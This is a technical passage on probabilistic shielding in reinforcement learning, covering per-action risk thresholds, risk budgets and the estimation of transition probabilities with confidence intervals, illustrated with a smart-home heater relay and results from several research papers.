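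In one of these worlds, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and slips with probability 0.1. Pranger and Könighofer tried thresholds of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, averaging five training runs for each. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In another world, an opponent patrols the grid. The shield's calculation assumed that the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent, and the threshold was zero. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal quickly, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture.

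### How small risks add up

A threshold on each action doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose a rule forbids a stuck heater, and the shield blocks any action with more than a 5 per cent risk of breaking that rule. Switching on the heater has a 1 per cent risk each time, so the shield always allows it. The chance that the heater sticks at least once in n uses is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4.9 per cent after five uses, 26 per cent after 30 and 95 per cent after 300.

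A longer horizon doesn't help, because the calculation assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after this one use, which here means never heating again. The calculated risk is therefore 1 per cent whether the horizon is ten steps or ten thousand. In fact the agent heats again every day, and the shield doesn't record this.

Pranger and Könighofer say that their shields provably enforce the chosen threshold. This holds for one risky action followed by the safest possible behaviour, but not for a whole run unless the threshold is zero. The risk over a whole run can be far above the intended limit. In a power-management task that Heck and colleagues simulated, the limit on the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state was 1 per cent. A shield that judged each action separately, allowing a fixed margin above the lowest risk, blocked nothing, and the actual probability was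 47.9 per cent.

### A risk budget in the state

The remedy is to make the remaining risk part of the state. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pair each state s with a budget q, the highest probability of future harm that the agent may still accept. At the start, q equals the overall limit. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it must also choose a budget q(s′) for each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

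Σ p(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q, summed over the next states s′

q(s′) ≥ β(s′) for each of them

Here β(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a forbidden state from s′. The upper condition keeps the agent from taking more risk than it is allowed, and the lower one keeps it from committing to a lower risk than the system can achieve.

For the relay, a stuck heater is already forbidden, so its budget must be 1. Using the heater therefore requires 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 q′ ≤ q, where q′ is the budget if the relay works. The most the agent can keep is

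q′ = (q − 0.01) / 0.99

The agent can use the heater five times, which lowers the budget from 5 per cent to 4.04, 3.07, 2.09, 1.10 and finally 0.10 per cent. The total risk is then 4.9 per cent. The agent may also use the remainder by heating once more with a probability of about one in ten. A limit of 10 per cent would allow ten uses in a 30-day period, which no fixed penalty could achieve when every day was the same.

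Dividing by 0.99 restores a little of the risk budget each time the relay works, because the possible failure did not happen. The difference is small over five uses but grows with more. With a limit of 26.1 per cent, the formula allows 30 uses, whereas subtracting one percentage point each time allows only 26.

The agent can also move its budget to where it is most useful. Suppose 1 per cent is left and there is a 20 per cent chance that a cold spell starts tomorrow. The agent can assign 5 per cent to the cold spell and nothing to mild weather, because 0.2 × 5 per cent is 1 per cent. It can then heat five times if the cold arrives.

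Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that obeys these conditions and depends only on the state and the budget keeps the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state within the initial limit. This guarantee holds from the beginning of training. They also prove that, if β is exact, the best policy under the shield achieves as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit in the original system.

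The shield must not use an underestimate of β. The usual calculation starts at zero and approaches β from below, so stopping it early would make the system look safer than it is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, which also produces an upper bound on β, and build the shield from that upper bound.

They tested the method on six simulated tasks with limits from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The largest, a version of Pac-Man, had more than 100,000 states even after they left the coins out of the safety calculation. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly in two tasks where the most direct route was too dangerous. Two standard algorithms for constrained MDPs also learned to respect the limit, but neither found a good policy in every task.

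The guarantee applies to each run separately, so an agent that trains for 1,000 runs with a limit of 1 per cent per run may cause harm in about ten of them. A real home doesn't restart, so a budget of 5 per cent would allow five uses of the heater in total. If the owner renewed the budget every month, the risk over a year could reach 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. Unless someone replaces the relay with a better one, the owner of a system that runs indefinitely has to choose between a budget that eventually runs out and a risk that keeps growing.

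### Budgets without a model

Calculating β requires the transition probabilities. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the calculation with a neural network that learns from experience to estimate the minimum future cost of each action. The budget limits the expected discounted total cost instead of the probability of harm. If the agent's preferred actions would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. For example, if a weld has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.005 and heating has an estimated cost of 0.01, the agent may heat with probability 0.5.

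The protection is only as good as the estimates. Suppose the network believes that the relay welds once in a thousand uses when the true figure is once in a hundred. A budget of 5 per cent then lasts for about 50 uses, with a real risk of about 40 per cent. The paper's guarantee takes such errors into account:

expected cost ≤ initial budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where Δ is the network's largest error for any state and action, and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.1, the second term is 20, which is more than the limits of 5 and 10 in the experiments. The bound is also loosest early in training, when the network has seen little. Starting with a smaller budget would leave some margin, but choosing the margin requires an idea of how wrong the network is.

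ProSh did better in practice than this bound suggests. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared it with five other algorithms on six simulated robot tasks, using three random starts for each. In two tasks that limit a robot's speed, ProSh stayed below the cost limit throughout. In two that require a robot to circle inside a boundary, it stayed below the limit after a few steps. In the two hardest tasks, which involve driving to a goal past hazards, its average cost stayed below the limit, but some runs exceeded it. Another algorithm was more consistently safe on those two tasks but earned almost no reward. Like the benchmark limits that Wagner and colleagues criticise, these cost limits still permit some violations. The proof that the shield preserves the best policy covers only deterministic systems, so it does not apply to the relay.

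### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

For the relay alone, a running total of past risk would be enough, because a run can continue without a weld in only one way. The problem is harder when chance can lead to different situations. In an example from Heck and colleagues, a system moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers one harmless action and one that is certain to cause harm, and the limit on the probability of harm is 50 per cent.

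A policy that takes the harmful action in only one of the states meets the limit, but one that takes it in both is certain to cause harm. Suppose the agent proposes the harmful action in the left-hand state. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done in the right-hand state, which the shield does not observe. If the shield blocks the action, it may be interfering with a policy that meets the limit. If it allows the action, it must block the harmful action in the right-hand state, which interferes with the policy that takes it only there. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a system for which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged.

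The risk budget avoids this problem because the agent has to provide more information. Before the random move, the agent must divide its 50 per cent between the two states. If it assigns 1 to the left and 0 to the right, the shield can allow the harmful action on the left and block the one on the right.

Heck and colleagues study shields that don't require such plans from the agent. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that did not occur. It never blocks an acceptable policy, but in the example it allows both harmful actions. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those situations. It always enforces the limit, but in the experiments it allowed the same actions as a strict shield.

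Their best alternative fixes which choices are allowed before a run begins. It starts as a strict shield, collects the choices that the agent proposes, and adds them one at a time, provided that even the most dangerous policy it would then allow stays within the risk limit. The order matters, since an unimportant choice added early can use up risk that a more useful one needs. The choices can come from old logs ("offline") or from the agent's own runs ("online"). An online shield may change only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could allow the harmful action in whichever of the two states the system reached, and the limit would no longer hold.

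The results below are for a simulated delivery drone with 1,859 states, controlled by an agent that ignores safety. Risk is the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state.

| Shield | Risk, 5% limit | Actions allowed | Risk, 20% limit | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Strict | 0.0% | 20.7% | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed margin for each action | 0.1% | 21.1% | 24.0% | 100% |
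| Online | 4.9% | 25.4% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Offline | 5.0% | 25.9% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Offline, ignoring history | 0.0% | 20.8% | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The fixed margin is almost as restrictive as a strict shield at the lower limit. At the higher limit it blocks nothing, and the risk exceeds the limit. The online and offline shields use the available risk much better, and the bottom row shows how much of that depends on keeping a record of the history. These two shields work less well when the agent's behaviour has no pattern to learn. When the drone acted at random, they allowed about 72 per cent of its actions, no more than the strict shield. The fixed margin allowed 84 per cent with a risk of 5.2 per cent, which is within a 20 per cent limit.

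### Are shields too cautious and too slow?

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, object that an action is rarely just safe or unsafe, especially when sensors are unreliable. They prefer to adjust the agent's probabilities:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

where P(safe | s) is the average safety of the agent's choices in that state. The new policy is never less safe than the old one in any state, and an action that is certain to cause harm gets a probability of zero. But for small risks the formula changes very little. If the agent chooses between "heater on" and "wait" with equal probability, the chance of heating falls from 50 to 49.7 per cent. The agent would go on using the relay, with no limit on the total risk.

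Yang and colleagues also point out that an agent may miss the best policy if it updates its action probabilities without accounting for the actions a shield blocks. This is a fault in the training method more than in the shield, because the agent can instead calculate its updates from the probabilities that remain after the blocked actions are masked, as the learning algorithm in Pranger and Könighofer's experiments does.

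An overly cautious shield can still reduce performance. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake in which each snake races to eat its own apples. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the shield kept the agent away from apples whenever there was a slight chance of a collision, and the opponent sometimes finished first. During training, a threshold of 50 per cent led to slightly higher rewards, but even the stricter shield was better than none. In a separate test with a simpler agent, the shielded player won 96 of 100 games and the unshielded one won 54.

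The shield has to stay on after training, because an agent that never experiences a collision doesn't learn to avoid one. Könighofer and colleagues trained an agent with a shield, then removed the shield and had the agent play 1,000 games. It won 698, while an agent trained without a shield won 870. Penalising every blocked action during training, with the same threshold, raised the shield-trained agent's wins only to 776. With a shield in place during play, all the agents won between 906 and 925 games.

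The amount of computation depends mainly on what the model includes. The door rule needs only six combinations of door and occupants, even if the owner added ten more devices and the home had 36,864 states. Without such simplifications, calculating everything in advance can take a long time. Könighofer and colleagues cite a time of about six hours for one of Jansen and colleagues' shields, which looked ten steps ahead.

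Their own shield calculates risks while the system is running, and only for states that the agent may reach next. In Snake, it could compute risks 17 steps ahead in less than a second in the worst case. Computation time grows exponentially with the horizon, and at almost 30 steps it averaged more than ten seconds. Heck and colleagues' online shield, which does most of its computation between runs, handled at least 700 decisions a second on systems with up to 87,000 states. It needed up to about 430 megabytes of memory, compared with 14 or less for the simpler shields.

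A short horizon saves time, but the agent may reach a state just beyond it where every action is dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the longest gap between two decisions, and calculating risks during operation only where the agent can safely wait for the result. In the home, waiting a few seconds is usually harmless, but it may not be when the agent has to unlock the door in a fire.

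## Estimating the transition probabilities from data

The heater calculations so far have assumed that the relay welds shut once in a hundred uses, but a real owner would not know this number. A shield with a risk threshold or a risk budget needs a probability for every uncertain transition, and someone has to estimate each one from records of what the system did.

### From counts to a single number

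The obvious estimate of p(s′ | s, a) is k/N, where N is the number of times in the records that the agent took action a in state s, and k is the number of those times that the system moved to state s′.

Suppose the heater has switched on 300 times and the relay has never welded. The observed proportion of welds is 0, so a shield that relies on it will let the agent use the heater without limit. But a relay with a 1% chance of welding on each use would still have about a 5% chance of lasting 300 uses without welding.

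Smoothing avoids the zero by adding imaginary observations to every possible next state. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use a formula that, with the same weight w for every next state, comes to

p̃(s′ | s, a) = (k + w − 1) / (N + m(w − 1))

where m is the number of possible next states. Each next state starts with w − 1 imaginary observations. Their experiments use w = 10, which gives the relay an estimated weld rate of 9 ÷ 318, or 2.8 per cent, after 300 clean uses. With w = 2 the estimate is 0.3 per cent. For rare failures, then, the choice of w can matter more than the data. A single number also hides how much evidence supports it, since an estimate of 1 per cent looks the same after 300 uses as after 30,000.

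### Ranges with a known error rate

A confidence interval is a range calculated so that it misses the true probability in at most a fraction δ of all possible data sets. The simplest version comes from Hoeffding's inequality. It extends from k/N − η to k/N + η, where

η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

With N = 300 and δ = 0.05, η is 0.078, so a weld rate of up to 7.8 per cent is consistent with the clean record. The square root is essential because without it η would be only 0.006, and the range would contain the true probability of heads in about one in seven runs of 300 fair coin tosses.

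Hoeffding's inequality gives a rare event the same margin as a coin toss, although the count of a rare event varies much less. The Clopper-Pearson method uses the exact distribution of the count instead. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use it in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*:

lower end = B⁻¹(δ/2; k, N − k + 1), or 0 if k = 0

upper end = B⁻¹(1 − δ/2; k + 1, N − k), or 1 if k = N

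Here B⁻¹(x; a, b) is the point below which a fraction x of the beta distribution with parameters a and b lies. For a record without failures, the upper end simplifies to

1 − (δ/2)^(1/N)

After 300 clean uses, this is 1.2 per cent.

The Clopper-Pearson interval can give a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality even with very few samples. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the example of a die that does not show a certain face in five throws. With δ = 0.1, the upper bound on that face's probability is 55 per cent under Hoeffding's inequality and 45 per cent under Clopper-Pearson. In the paper's tests, better statistics and better use of the model's structure reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of a hundred.

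A third kind of range, the linearly updated interval, starts from an earlier range and moves it towards the data:

new lower end = (n × old lower end + k) / (n + N)

new upper end = (n × old upper end + k) / (n + N)

The strength n is the number of observations that the old range counts for. Suilen and colleagues begin with a range from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and two strengths, 5 and 10. They use 10 if the data agree with the old ranges and 5 if the data conflict with them, so that surprising data have more influence. After 300 clean uses, the relay's upper end is 5 × 0.9999 ÷ 305, or 1.6 per cent. (The clean record counts as a conflict, because the heater worked every time and the old range allowed at most 99.99 per cent.)

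These intervals have no guaranteed error rate, as both Meggendorfer and colleagues and *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) point out. For 300 tosses of a fair coin, the interval is only about three percentage points wide and contains the true value about 40 per cent of the time.

Linearly updated intervals can follow a probability that changes. The other two methods assume that it stays the same, which is doubtful for a relay whose contacts wear. Suppose the upper end of the interval for welding is 0.2 per cent after 3,000 uses, and the relay then welds five times in the next 100. With a strength of 3,000, the upper end rises only to 0.35 per cent. If the designer caps the strength at 100, it rises to 2.6 per cent. Suilen and colleagues tested such a cap by swapping the probabilities partway through a simulated task. Of the three methods they compared,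 only linearly updated intervals led to the best policy both before and after the change.

### How many trials the relay needs

The table shows how many uses without a weld are needed to lower the upper end to a given level. The first two methods use 95 per cent confidence.

| Upper end | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson | Linearly updated (no guarantee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 738 | 72 | 95 |
| 1% | 18,445 | 368 | 495 |
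| 0.1% | 1,844,440 | 3,688 | 4,995 |

At one use a day, 3,700 uses without a weld take ten years, and a single weld raises the requirement to about 5,600 uses. If the relay welds once in a hundred uses, 3,700 uses would produce about 37 welds, so the manufacturer should do this testing on a workbench rather than in somebody's home.

A guarantee for the whole home holds only if every interval is right. The usual method is the union bound, which limits the probability that at least one interval is wrong to the sum of the intervals' error probabilities. Dividing a total error probability of 5 per cent equally among the 9,072 entries in the home's transition table gives each entry about 0.00055 per cent. The relay then needs about 12,800 clean trials instead of 3,700. The increase is fairly small because the number of trials depends on the logarithm of δ.

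The union bound requires dividing the error probability among the transitions. In the text of their paper, Suilen and colleagues instead divide the margin η, which would make the ranges narrower as the model grows.

The larger problem is that every state-action pair needs its own trials. With 252 pairs and 12,800 trials each, the home would need 3.2 million trials, which would take about six years at one a minute. Engineers who know how the devices work can reduce this number. For example, the relay is no more likely to weld when the front door is unlocked, so the trials from all 12 states in which the heater is off can count towards one estimate. Meggendorfer and colleagues also need less data because they assign little or none of the error probability to parts of the model that need no precise estimate.

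Counts in Jarvis's table have the same problem. If a household's actions occur independently at a steady rate, a count of 3 in four weeks is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 per four weeks, and a count of 9 is consistent with 4.1 to 17.1. Both ranges include the threshold of 5, so either action could easily fall on the other side of it in another four weeks.

### Why data cannot prove that a transition is impossible

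The upper end of the interval never reaches zero, however long the clean record. After a million uses without a weld, a weld rate of one in a million is still plausible. This matters most for a system that runs indefinitely. A relay with a one-in-a-billion chance of welding on each use will eventually weld if people use it forever, but no finite record can distinguish it from a relay that can't weld. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, conclude that without further assumptions, it is impossible in general to guarantee whether a system will ever reach a given state.

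The transition graph is one of two kinds of prior knowledge that can fill the gap. A transition that the graph excludes gets a probability of exactly zero without any trials. The guarantee then depends on the graph being correct, and the lists of faults that Shih and colleagues obtained from language models left out some feasible ones.

The other is a minimum probability, p_min, for every transition that can occur. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add the lower ends of the intervals for all the next states that have occurred. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, so no other transition can occur, apart from the error that the confidence level already allows. With p_min at 1 per cent, 368 clean uses would therefore rule out a weld at 95 per cent confidence.

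But an engineer probably cannot know p_min without knowing the faults. Suppose the relay welds once in a thousand uses and the engineer has set p_min at 1 per cent. There is then a 69 per cent chance that the relay gets through 368 uses without welding, in which case the engineer would wrongly conclude that welding is impossible.

### Interval MDPs

An interval MDP gives each uncertain transition a range of probabilities and each impossible transition a probability of zero. It represents every ordinary MDP whose probabilities lie within these ranges and sum to 1 for each state and action. The lower bounds are usually above zero, so that every MDP it represents has the same transition graph. Robust MDPs are a broader class in which the set of possible probabilities can have any shape.

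A shield can read the ranges in two ways. In the worst-case reading, the probability of staying safe for h steps after action a is

Vₕ(s, a) = min Σ p(s′) Vₕ₋₁(s′)

where the minimum is over all probabilities p that fit the ranges. The best-case reading takes the maximum instead. In both, the agent still chooses the safest available action at each later step.

Finding the minimum is easy. A program gives every next state its lower end, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous next states until each reaches its upper end. Suppose "heater on" can have three results:

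| Result | Range | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater comes on | 95% to 99.5% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Command gets lost | 0.3% to 4% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Relay welds | 0.1% to 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Dividing the remaining probability differently between the two harmless results would not change the risk. A shield that allows a risk of at most 1 per cent blocks the heater if it assumes the worst case and allows it if it assumes the best case. Researchers call the first shield robust and the second optimistic. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, the robust shield never underestimates the risk, but it also blocks actions merely because there is little data about them.

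### Point estimates and intervals compared

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine the worst-case reading with the risk budget that an earlier paper introduced for systems with known probabilities. When the agent divides its budget among the possible next states, the average may not exceed the current budget for any probabilities within the ranges:

max Σ p(s′) q(s′) ≤ q

With a budget of 5 per cent and the true weld rate of 1 per cent, the agent may use the heater five times. If the only data are 300 uses of an identical relay without a weld, the shield must use a rate of 1.2 per cent, which allows the agent to use the heater four times. A record of 3,700 relay uses without a weld would allow it to use the heater 51 times.

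Every policy the shield allows provably meets the safety limit if the ranges contain the true probabilities. The chance that a range is wrong adds to the risk that the limit permits. With 95 per cent confidence in the ranges and a risk limit of 5 per cent, the overall chance of harm could be almost 10 per cent.

The experiments used two versions each of three simulated environments:

- In Media Streaming, the agent fills a data buffer slowly or quickly. In one version it should use the fast option at most 50 times, and in the other the fast option tends to raise a "danger level".
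- In Colour Bomb, the agent crosses a 15 × 15 grid where one move in ten goes wrong. It must avoid bombs or, in the other version, reach a medic within ten steps of hitting one and stay there for another step.
- In Pacman, the agent collects coins and must avoid a ghost. In the slippery version, one of Pacman's moves in ten also goes wrong.

A simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. With 20,000 samples per pair, the Colour Bomb grid alone requires 225 × 5 × 20,000 = 22.5 million simulated moves. The researchers compared four shields: one used the true probabilities, one used sample proportions, and two used Clopper-Pearson intervals. One of the interval shields was given the transition graph, and the other was given only a minimum probability.

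The shields based on plain proportions often achieved high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. Both interval shields stayed within the limit. Their rewards were lower at first and approached those of the fully informed shield as samples accumulated. With too few samples, for example in slippery Pacman, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The shield without the graph also needed a minimum number of samples to establish which transitions exist.

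The evaluation runs were small. The researchers measured safety over 15 episodes at a time and repeated each experiment with three random starts. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for how much such a test shows. If every safety probability is equally plausible beforehand, then after s safe episodes and no unsafe ones, the confidence that the true probability is at least p is

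1 − p^(s + 1)

In ordinary Pacman, a policy must be safe in 95 per cent of episodes. Fifteen safe episodes give 56 per cent confidence that a policy meets this requirement, and 45 give 91 per cent. The Colour Bomb version requires safety in 99 per cent of episodes, and 45 safe episodes give only 37 per cent confidence that a policy achieves it.

A policy can also appear to fail by chance. One that is safe in exactly 95 per cent of episodes has a 39 per cent chance of scoring below 95 per cent over 45 episodes. The failures of the plain proportions are convincing mainly because they recur across sample sizes and environments and because theory predicts them. The proof is much stronger evidence for the interval shields than the test is. The other four environments allow a violation in half of all episodes, far more than a homeowner would accept.

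### Learning the probabilities during training

All those samples came from a simulator, where the agent could try any action in any state. Brorholt and colleagues consider an agent that has no such simulator and must learn the probabilities while it acts. It knows the transition graph and starts without any data. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from all the data so far.
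2. Compute a shield from the estimates.
3. Let the agent learn for 1,000 episodes with this shield, using Q-learning.
4. Add every transition that occurred to the data.

By default, the estimates are linearly updated intervals, and the shield uses the worst-case probabilities within them. It calculates each action's risk over the next 100 steps and allows actions with a risk of up to 5 per cent. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

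A 95 per cent confidence interval is valid at its stated level only if the analyst fixes the number of trials in advance and looks at the result once. Kueffner and colleagues prove that for standard methods, including Hoeffding's and Clopper-Pearson, recomputing the interval after every trial can guarantee that some interval eventually misses the true value. They found this mistake in the correctness proofs of several earlier methods.

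One remedy is to give each successive check a smaller share of the error probability. If the i-th check gets a share proportional to 1/i², and someone checks after every use, the relay needs about 24,400 clean uses to get below 0.1 per cent. Kueffner and colleagues recommend confidence sequences, which are ranges designed to be valid at all times together. For a clean record, one of theirs rules out a weld rate q once

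(N + 1)(1 − q)^N < δ

which takes about 12,400 uses. On average, their software needed a fiftieth of the samples that the previous best method did.

Brorholt and colleagues also test a version with Hoeffding intervals. This version splits the error probability among the transitions but not among the updates, so its guarantee applies to each shield separately, not to training as a whole.

The experiments covered 21 configurations in five simulated environments, with 100 repetitions of each configuration. In "aircraft", the agent must avoid a plane that changes altitude at random. In "antlion", an ant must get around a predator, and in "sinkholes", the agent must avoid holes on the way to its goals. In "crossroads", the agent can take a safe road or a more rewarding but dangerous one. In "gravity", the agent collects rewards near a gravity well without crashing into it. The baselines were an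 unshielded agent, which received a penalty for violations, and an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

In most environments, the agent committed about as many violations during training with the learned shield as with the fully informed one. The unshielded agent was generally less safe, most clearly in crossroads and gravity. In gravity, its final policy crashed in 99.2 per cent of episodes, despite the penalty, and earned a reward of 30.4. With the fully informed shield, the final policy crashed in 4.5 per cent of episodes and earned 19.9. With the learned shield, it crashed about as often, in about 4 per cent of episodes, but earned only 8.3.

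In three of the environments, the agent's performance also dropped for a while after the first update. The new shield allowed different actions, so the agent had to adjust its policy.

### Where caution and short horizons failed

In aircraft, the final policy with the learned shield was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes, above the 5 per cent threshold for a single action. It was slightly riskier than the policy with the fully informed shield and earned slightly more. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds a mediocre route early and collects most of its data there. The ranges along this route narrow, so it looks safer than routes the agent has rarely tried. The worst-case shield then keeps the agent on it, even if a safer one exists. An optimistic shield lets the agent try the alternatives until the data show that they are dangerous.

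More frequent shield updates led to more unsafe aircraft episodes: 12.9 per cent were unsafe when the shield changed every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0 per cent when it changed every 2,000. This was probably because the early shields committed the agent to a route on even less data. No update interval was best everywhere. In gravity, for instance, updating every 2,000 episodes gave the highest reward but also the highest risk.

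The horizon mattered in crossroads and gravity but hardly at all in aircraft, where an episode lasts only 20 steps:

| Steps ahead | Aircraft, unsafe | Crossroads, unsafe | Crossroads, reward | Gravity, unsafe | Gravity, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.2% | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 8.3% | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 8.3% | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 8.3% | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
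| 200 | 8.3% | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In crossroads, the agent chooses a road at the start and then follows it for 100 steps. A shield that looks 75 steps ahead allows the dangerous road, and the agent is no safer than without a shield. When the danger is within 75 steps, the agent can no longer change roads, and the shield can only allow the least dangerous action left. Better estimates of the transition probabilities would not help, because the end of the road is more than 75 steps away when the agent chooses.

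In gravity, every increase in the horizon improved safety but reduced reward. Part of that reduction comes from uncertainty, because a worst-case calculation assumes the most dangerous probabilities at each step and the excess caution builds up over a long horizon.

### Acting outside the shield to learn

A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less strict. At the start, the relay's weld rate could be anything from 0.01 to 99.99 per cent. The worst-case shield treats an unknown risk like a high one, so it blocks "heater on". The agent then never uses the heater, and the range never narrows.

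Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent explore without the shield in one step out of 20, picking at random from all actions, including the blocked ones. With the home's seven actions and one step a minute, the agent would try "heater on" about ten times in a day on which the heater was otherwise off. After 95 uses without a weld, the upper end of the linearly updated interval would fall to 5 per cent and the shield would start to allow heating. But a relay that welds once in a hundred uses has a 62 per cent chance of welding at least once in those 95 uses.

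When Brorholt and colleagues restricted exploration to allowed actions, the agent generally stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in antlion and gravity the restriction kept the agent from finding better routes.

The estimation method also affects how much the agent explores. In one antlion run, an agent with smoothed point estimates hardly left its starting area. A probable reason is that the prior weight of 10 gives every possible accident nine imaginary observations before the agent has tried anything. Agents with interval estimates reached the goal, though only along narrow paths.

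When exploration is unshielded, the shield's limit does not hold during training. A home that is empty for eight hours a day would still get more than three random unlock commands in those hours, far too many for a front door.

The home does not need this data, because the effect of unlocking a door is already known. It would make more sense to keep the written rules in force at all times and let the agent override the shield only where missing data caused the block and a mistake would be tolerable. Brorholt and colleagues suggest two other refinements for future work: starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter over time, and directing exploration towards actions the agent has rarely tried.

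### Building a shield from old records

If a system has already been running under another controller, an agent can use offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from a fixed set of old records and needs no exploration. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a shield from such records. Someone has to supply the transition graph and identify the unsafe and target states. The program computes Hoeffding intervals with an overall confidence of 90 per cent, then calculates the worst-case probability that each action prevents the system from reaching a target safely. The shield removes actions for which this probability is too high.

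They combine the shield with an existing method that improves on the old controller's policy only where the data are sufficient. For a state-action pair with few records (three or fewer in most of their experiments), the method copies the old policy. Copying assumes that the old policy is safe, which may be false, so the shield corrects the old policy too. Suppose the old controller, in some state, waits with probability 0.6, turns on the heater with probability 0.3 and unlocks the door with probability 0.1. If the shield forbids unlocking, it divides that 0.1 equally between the other two actions, so the controller waits with probability 0.65 and turns on the heater with probability 0.35.

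Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times on four simulated tasks: randomly generated systems, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states. With small data sets, the shielded methods did better than the unshielded ones on average and in the worst 1 per cent of runs. In Pacman, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run, whatever the size of the data set. On the frozen lake, small data sets led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With large data sets, the shielded and unshielded methods did about equally well.

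The old controllers in these tests chose actions at random unusually often, half the time in three tasks and 95 per cent of the time in the boat task. This made them easy to improve by removing dangerous actions and produced plenty of data about danger. A home's existing thermostat and locks would provide much less of this data. If an action never appears in the records, the estimated range for its transition probabilities stays at almost 0 to 1, so a worst-case shield will usually block it, just as Jarvis gives it a null.

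The statistical guarantee probably contributes little to the Pacman result. With four actions in each of 118,000 states, the error probability has to cover at least 472,000 transitions. A Hoeffding margin of one percentage point, which is the risk the Pacman shield allows, would then require about 80,000 records of each action in each state. Where there are too few records and no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the actions closest to it. The shield can still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but the proof assumes that at least one action in every state meets the threshold.

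More data can make a shielded controller worse. As the ranges narrow, the worst-case risks of some actions fall below the threshold, and the shield stops blocking them. In some tasks, the shielded version of the old policy therefore performed worse with larger data sets. Galesloot and colleagues chose thresholds that worked well for small data sets and kept them fixed. They report that it is difficult to find a single threshold that suits both small and large data sets.

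## Systems with continuous physics

Counting transitions works only if the same states recur. Exact room temperatures almost never repeat, so nearly every state in a record of them would occur only once. A transition table would also need infinitely many rows, so a probability density replaces it. The density is a curve whose area over a range gives the probability that the next temperature falls in that range.

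When temperature is continuous, every exact value has probability zero, including the harmless ones, so zero probability no longer identifies a forbidden transition. Rules must instead forbid regions, such as temperatures above 23°C. If the temperature one minute from now is normally distributed with a mean of 22.8°C and a standard deviation of 0.1°C, the probability of breaking that rule is 2.3 per cent.

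A normal distribution also gives every range of values some probability, even far from the mean, so a shield that permits no risk would block every action. Designers therefore either assume a maximum size for disturbances or accept a small risk.

The examples below use one room with a limit of 23°C. The heater's power u can be anything from 0 to 1, it is 5°C outside, and the temperature T changes each minute by

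dT/dt = 0.3u − 0.01(T − 5)

At 20°C, half power exactly balances the heat loss.

### Computing a shield on cells

One approach turns the continuous system back into a finite one. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Divide the state space into equal rectangular cells.
2. Keep only the cells that lie entirely within the permitted region.
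3. For each cell and action, find every cell that the system could reach in one step from any point in the original cell.
4. Remove each cell that has no action certain to lead to a remaining cell, and repeat until nothing changes.

The last step is the same backward calculation that produces a strict shield for the front door. During operation, the controller looks up the current cell and allows only the actions that keep the system in the remaining cells.

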